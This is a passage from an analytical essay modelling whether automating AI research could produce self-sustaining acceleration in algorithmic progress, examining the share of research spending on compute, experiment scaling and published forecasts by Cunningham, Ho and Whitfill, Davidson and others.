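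This suggests that θ could be high, because a laboratory with abundant AI researchers could run such searches routinely. How much compute they save depends on the size of the target model. If training data grow in proportion to model size, 256 runs at 34 million parameters use about four times as much compute as a single run at 268 million. The same search would use less than a thousandth of the compute needed to train a model with 34 billion parameters, but the experiment did not test extrapolation to a model that much larger. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when extrapolating the loss, and recommend using small models to learn how a method behaves as it scales instead of relying on exact predictions. They used this approach to compare two positions for the normalisation layers in a Transformer, a question that had taken the field years to settle, and found that one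 works better as models grow. They expect research on training data to need different techniques.

AI systems might also predict results without running the experiment. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested this with more than 2,600 records of past experiments, which had used over 171,000 hours on H100 chips. Records from three other pretraining projects helped a language model choose among possible changes to Qwen3. They reduced its selection regret, the gain it missed by not picking the best option, by 78 percent. In a longer search with a fixed number of trials, records from other projects raised the best improvement found by 11.6 percent, and records from the same project raised it by 15.8 percent.

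Such predictions could let a laboratory learn more from each chip as its AI researchers improve, which would raise θ. Yet adding the records could improve the rankings more than switching to another language model or letting it reason for longer. The predictions were good because someone had already run the experiments. If each new generation of models needs new records at its own scale, better prediction will reduce the need for compute but not remove it.

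AI agents now find improvements to small models on their own, and whether these improvements hold in larger models bears directly on θ. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes Qiushi Engine, a system that designs small-scale experiments, revises its explanations and uses them to build the next model. The paper does not establish when the conditions it identified recur in larger models or how they vary with scale.

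Cunningham and colleagues also say it is unknown whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute. Laboratories could investigate this with their existing records. For each generation of models, they could look for the smallest experiment that correctly predicted which changes would help in the final training run. If the effective compute of that experiment grew tenfold while that of the final run grew a hundredfold, κ and θ would both be about 0.5.

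## What each path of the share implies for self-sustaining acceleration

Acceleration in AI progress is self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster while human labour and physical compute stay fixed. This requires better software to raise research effort quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whether it can depends partly on the compute share, because better software supplies more cognitive labour but not more chips.

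### The condition when chips stay fixed

In the law of motion, algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate δ · R^λ · A^(−β). This rate increases over time if λ · g_R is greater than β · g_A. In a fully automated laboratory with fixed chips, a 1 percent rise in A adds 1 percent to cognitive labour and θ percent to useful experimentation, so

g_R = [(1 − s) + sθ] · g_A

Progress therefore accelerates if

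(λ/β) · [(1 − s) + sθ] > 1

The left side of the condition is the strength of the feedback from software to research. The condition stays the same even if the laboratory can move chips between experiments and AI researchers, because at the best split, moving one more chip makes no difference.

If better algorithms do not reduce the compute that experiments need (θ = 0), acceleration is self-sustaining only if the compute share is below 1 − β/λ. A return to research (λ/β) of 2 allows any share below one half, and a return of 4 allows any share below three quarters. With a return of one or less, no positive share is low enough. If better algorithms do reduce the compute that experiments need, acceleration can be self-sustaining even at a share of one, provided that θ times the return exceeds one.

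If the compute share rises, acceleration can start and later stop. The table shows the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at which progress stops accelerating, assuming a return of 2, a starting share of one third and a fixed split of the chips.

| θ | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 times | 2 times |
| 0.25 | about 10,000 times | 6 times |
| 0.5 or more | never | never |

With θ at zero and strong complementarity, the acceleration would end almost immediately. With mild complementarity, it would last for five doublings of efficiency, equal to about three years of progress if efficiency triples each year.

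Cunningham and colleagues describe another way an acceleration could be temporary. AI may improve only some of the algorithms that a training run needs, probably those that take little compute to test. Suppose two steps each account for half of a run's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, the whole run would be only twice as efficient. A low compute share in one kind of research therefore does not guarantee lasting acceleration if other necessary work still requires large experiments.

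### What OpenAI's growth implies

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the condition to OpenAI. They put the annual growth rate of compute at 1.3, of staff at 0.85 and of algorithmic efficiency at 1.1. These are logarithmic rates, equivalent to growth of 3.7-fold, 2.3-fold and threefold a year. The return to research is then

λ/β = 1.1 / [1.3s + 0.85(1 − s)]

A high compute share means that better software does less to raise future research effort. It also lowers the estimated return on research effort, because compute has grown faster than staff.

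| Compute share | Return to research | Feedback strength if θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 2/3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 |

Ho and Whitfill used a share of two thirds, the middle of a range from 0.59 to 0.75 that they based on OpenAI's 2024 budget. Their other estimates of the return, based on counts of published papers, had central values above one. But a share of two thirds cuts the feedback to a third of the return, which put all of them below one. Tadepalli's 49 percent applies to the first row of the table, where experiments do not matter.

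At these growth rates, the feedback exceeds one only if the share is below 0.16. A higher θ does not change this threshold if θ was equally high in the past, because experiments that needed less compute would then also explain part of past progress. With a share of two thirds, increasing θ from zero to 0.5 raises the feedback only from 0.32 to 0.48.

The threshold is much more sensitive to the growth rates. With OpenAI's staff growing only 1.6-fold a year, the figure used earlier, the threshold rises to about 0.33. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of efficiency growth of up to tenfold a year, counting improvements made after a model's initial training. With tenfold growth and Ho and Whitfill's input figures, the threshold is 0.53, which is still below most of the shares that laboratories' budgets suggest, though no longer far below them.

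Ho and Whitfill also point out that OpenAI benefits from research done elsewhere. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so counting them would lower the estimated growth of inputs and raise the estimated return. But with a share of two thirds, the correction would have to be large to bring the feedback up to one, cutting the growth of total research effort from 3.2-fold a year to 1.4-fold.

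A further assumption is that doubling training efficiency is worth exactly as much as doubling the number of AI researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) guesses that it is worth about two such doublings, because the laboratory can use the gain to train more capable researchers. This would double the feedback, to 1.5 if the compute share is one third and 0.64 if it is two thirds. More capable researchers could therefore make acceleration self-sustaining if the share is low, but probably not if it is high.

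All these figures count growth in compute as growth in experiments. Suppose instead that every useful experiment has to be as large as the biggest training runs, and that these runs grew as fast as experiment compute. The number of useful experiments then stayed constant, and all past growth in research effort came from staff. The share cancels out of the calculation, and the feedback is 1.1/0.85, or 1.29. This is surprising, because the need for large experiments is one of the main reasons to expect a bottleneck. But the result holds only at the start. If labour and frontier-scale experiments are strong complements, the share would soon rise and the feedback would fall below one.

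The growth model may also exaggerate the speed of an acceleration. It sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so in the model, a sudden large increase in AI researchers would produce almost instant progress. But real experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Epoch AI argues that these constraints could delay an explosion even when past growth rates suggest that the feedback is strong enough to cause one.

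### A threshold based on AI capability

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a compute share by asking how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

They again assume a return of one, and estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to accelerate, those 4.5 points must more than double research effort, which requires each point to raise it by roughly 15 percent.

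The comparison with recent experience starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no advantage at the start, their productivity rose 9 percent per point, which corresponds to a feedback strength of about 0.56.

The true value could be much lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also note that speeding up staff raises research output by a smaller factor, because labour is only one input. If the fourfold gain applies to all cognitive labour, research effort rose by about 6 percent per point with a compute share of one third, and by about 3 percent with a share of two thirds.

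The value of each point could also have been rising, since the 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI systems went from completing code to doing whole research tasks. If all the gain came with the last eight points, each of those points was worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

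### How much a laboratory would have to spend on AI researchers

As described earlier, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more point on the index is worth 15 to 30 percent more inference compute. We can use this estimate to link the threshold to spending. In their formula, each point raises research effort by this gain, γ (0.15 to 0.3), times the fraction of research spending that goes to running AI researchers.

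They do not combine the formula with their threshold, but dividing 0.15 by γ gives the fraction of the research budget that a laboratory must spend on AI researchers for the feedback to reach one. This is half the budget if γ is 0.3 and all of it if γ is 0.15. In a fully automated laboratory that minimises costs, the rest of the budget goes to experiments, so acceleration requires a compute share of about one half or less, even with the most favourable γ.

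Laboratories probably spend far less than this on AI researchers today. In the earlier example based on OpenAI's inference use, AI researchers accounted for about 6 percent of research spending. At that share, the formula gives less than 2 percent more research effort per point. OpenAI reported that the fraction of its research compute going to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. The fraction must have started below 1 percent, but its current level can't be worked out from that statement.

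The 2 percent from spending is far below the 9 percent from staff reports. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, or laboratories may be buying less inference than would be worthwhile. The formula may also give too low a figure during the transition, because it counts the benefit of making existing AI researchers better but not the tasks a more capable system could take over from people. The estimates behind γ date from 2023 and come from two studies of different tasks, so the threshold of one half is uncertain. It would be lower if better software also made AI researchers cheaper to run, a gain the formula does not count separately.

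### What earlier forecasts assume about compute

Forecasts by Tom Davidson and his co-authors treat the compute share quite differently. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, do not use an explicit share. They compare software progress with growth in the number of researchers and conclude that software doubles one to four times each time cumulative research doubles. They then lower this range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers also had growing amounts of compute. The lower values apply if progress requires large experiments, and the higher ones if methods that need little compute, such as better prompting, can produce large gains.

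Halving the range is a judgement, and it implies a compute share of about 0.4. At that share, using Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, labour accounts for half of the past growth in research effort. If the share is two thirds, labour accounts for only a quarter, and the range should be about 0.25 to 1. Self-sustaining acceleration would then be unlikely even at the top of the range.

Forethought's paper, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, explicitly sets the share s at one half by giving labour and compute equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas model. It holds experiment compute fixed. The median estimate of the feedback is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to 4 to allow for more capable AI and improvements after initial training. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute does not grow, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer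 look for algorithms that suit ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time.

The reduction from 4 to 3 seems too small for a share of one half. If OpenAI's growth rates are typical, labour contributed only about 40 percent of past growth in research effort, so the 4 should fall to about 1.6. The remaining reductions would then leave a median of about 0.6. Forethought defends the smaller reduction by arguing that the most important experiments grow with the largest models, so more compute has not allowed more of them. The reduction would be about right if the number of useful experiments had grown by a third a year. The paper's central forecast depends on a view of past experiments that is hard to verify.

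Its Cobb-Douglas assumption matters at least as much. Davidson and Houlden imagine a laboratory replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. After allowing for duplicated work, this is like making the original researchers about 230 times as fast. Their formula gives an initial speed-up of 15 times, though they use a more cautious median of eight in the forecast. The next table keeps their central values for the other parameters but replaces Cobb-Douglas with a CES function and leaves out any limit on how good software can become.

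| ρ | Initial speed-up | Compute share afterwards | Feedback afterwards | Time to improve software a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 times | 0.50 | 1.20 | 7 weeks |
| −0.1 | 11 times | 0.63 | 0.88 | 3 months |
| −0.2 | 7.5 times | 0.75 | 0.60 | 6 months |
| −1 | 2 times | 0.996 | 0.01 | 3 years |

The large increase in labour that speeds up research also raises the compute share. If ρ is below about −0.06, the feedback is less than one when the automated laboratory starts work, so its progress slows from then on. Davidson's preferred range for ρ, from −0.2 to zero, therefore includes both acceleration and slowdown. If the feedback were 3.6, the highest value in the paper's range, instead of 1.2, progress would still accelerate at first with ρ at −0.2.

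Progress can still be fast when the feedback is below one. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting gains in capability as well as efficiency, so a thousandfold improvement would take two and a half years at the recent pace. With mild complementarity, the automated laboratory achieves the same improvement in six months, with no acceleration after the initial speed-up. For forecasts of a year or so, the size of that speed-up can matter more than whether the feedback exceeds one. With strong complementarity, however, automation does not even make up for the lack of new chips.

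Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of overall AI progress would happen within one year, and about 20 percent for more than ten years. They sample the strength of the feedback and the initial speed-up independently. If labour and compute are complements, the two should be linked, because a larger influx of labour leaves the feedback weaker, and the most extreme outcomes would then be less likely than they forecast.

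A fixed supply of chips also limits how often a laboratory can train a new model. Eth and Davidson argue that the laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could finish a run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for capability. They expect training times to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

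### When the supply of chips grows

In practice, laboratories will keep buying chips. Suppose a fully automated laboratory's research compute grows at a rate g_C. If the feedback is below one and the share is constant, progress settles at

g_A = (λ/β) · g_C / (1 − feedback strength)

New chips raise research effort directly, and the resulting software raises it again. With the growth rates for OpenAI and θ at zero, efficiency would eventually improve each year by the following factors:

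| Compute share | Compute grows 3.7-fold a year | Compute grows 1.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | about 210 times | 15 times |
| 2/3 | 6.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 3.0 times | 1.7 times |

If the compute share is one, software progress follows the growth of compute. Automation then leaves software progress at today's pace of threefold a year, and a slowdown in chip purchases slows it in proportion. If the share is one third, the same purchases would support progress so fast that its difference from a self-sustaining acceleration would hardly matter.

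If the compute share rises from two thirds toward one, progress would temporarily speed up toward about sixfold a year, then slow to around 3.5-fold. Such a path can still lead to very capable AI. In Kwa's forecast of 99 percent automation around 2032, for instance, most of the growth in research output comes from compute.

The growth of compute may itself depend on AI progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite, within six years.

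Chips are no longer a fixed input in this model, so a high compute share does not by itself prevent an explosion. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. For experiments, that would mean automating chip design and production, because automating the researchers' tasks alone would not remove the need for compute.

A version of this condition for a single AI company shows how much investment would be needed. Let η be the percentage rise in spending on chips when effective compute, A · T, rises by 1 percent. Leaving out data, and assuming that a fully automated company can buy chips at a constant price, the more general condition in Cunningham and colleagues becomes

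feedback strength + η · (1 + λ/β) > 1

With the OpenAI figures, η must exceed 0.13 if the compute share is one third, 0.35 if it is two thirds and 0.54 if it is one. The required response of investment rises with the share but remains finite even when the share is one.

Past growth gives a very rough idea of η. Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of about threefold a year at AI companies. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, as mentioned earlier, and algorithmic efficiency tripled, so effective compute grew 12- to 15-fold a year. If spending on chips follows revenue, η is a little above 0.4, which would be enough for a share of two thirds but not for a share of one. This is weak evidence, because revenue also grows as more customers adopt existing AI, and companies have paid for much of their compute with investors' money.

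Acceleration through investment would also be slower, since companies have to earn or raise the money and then wait for factories and data centres to be built. The assumption of constant chip prices fails if the whole industry tries to expand at once, unless AI also improves chip technology or production. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop alone would sustain an acceleration at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

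With a compute share near one, anything that slows the building of data centres would also slow software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. They also say the economy might not grow fast enough to keep paying for larger investments in AI research.
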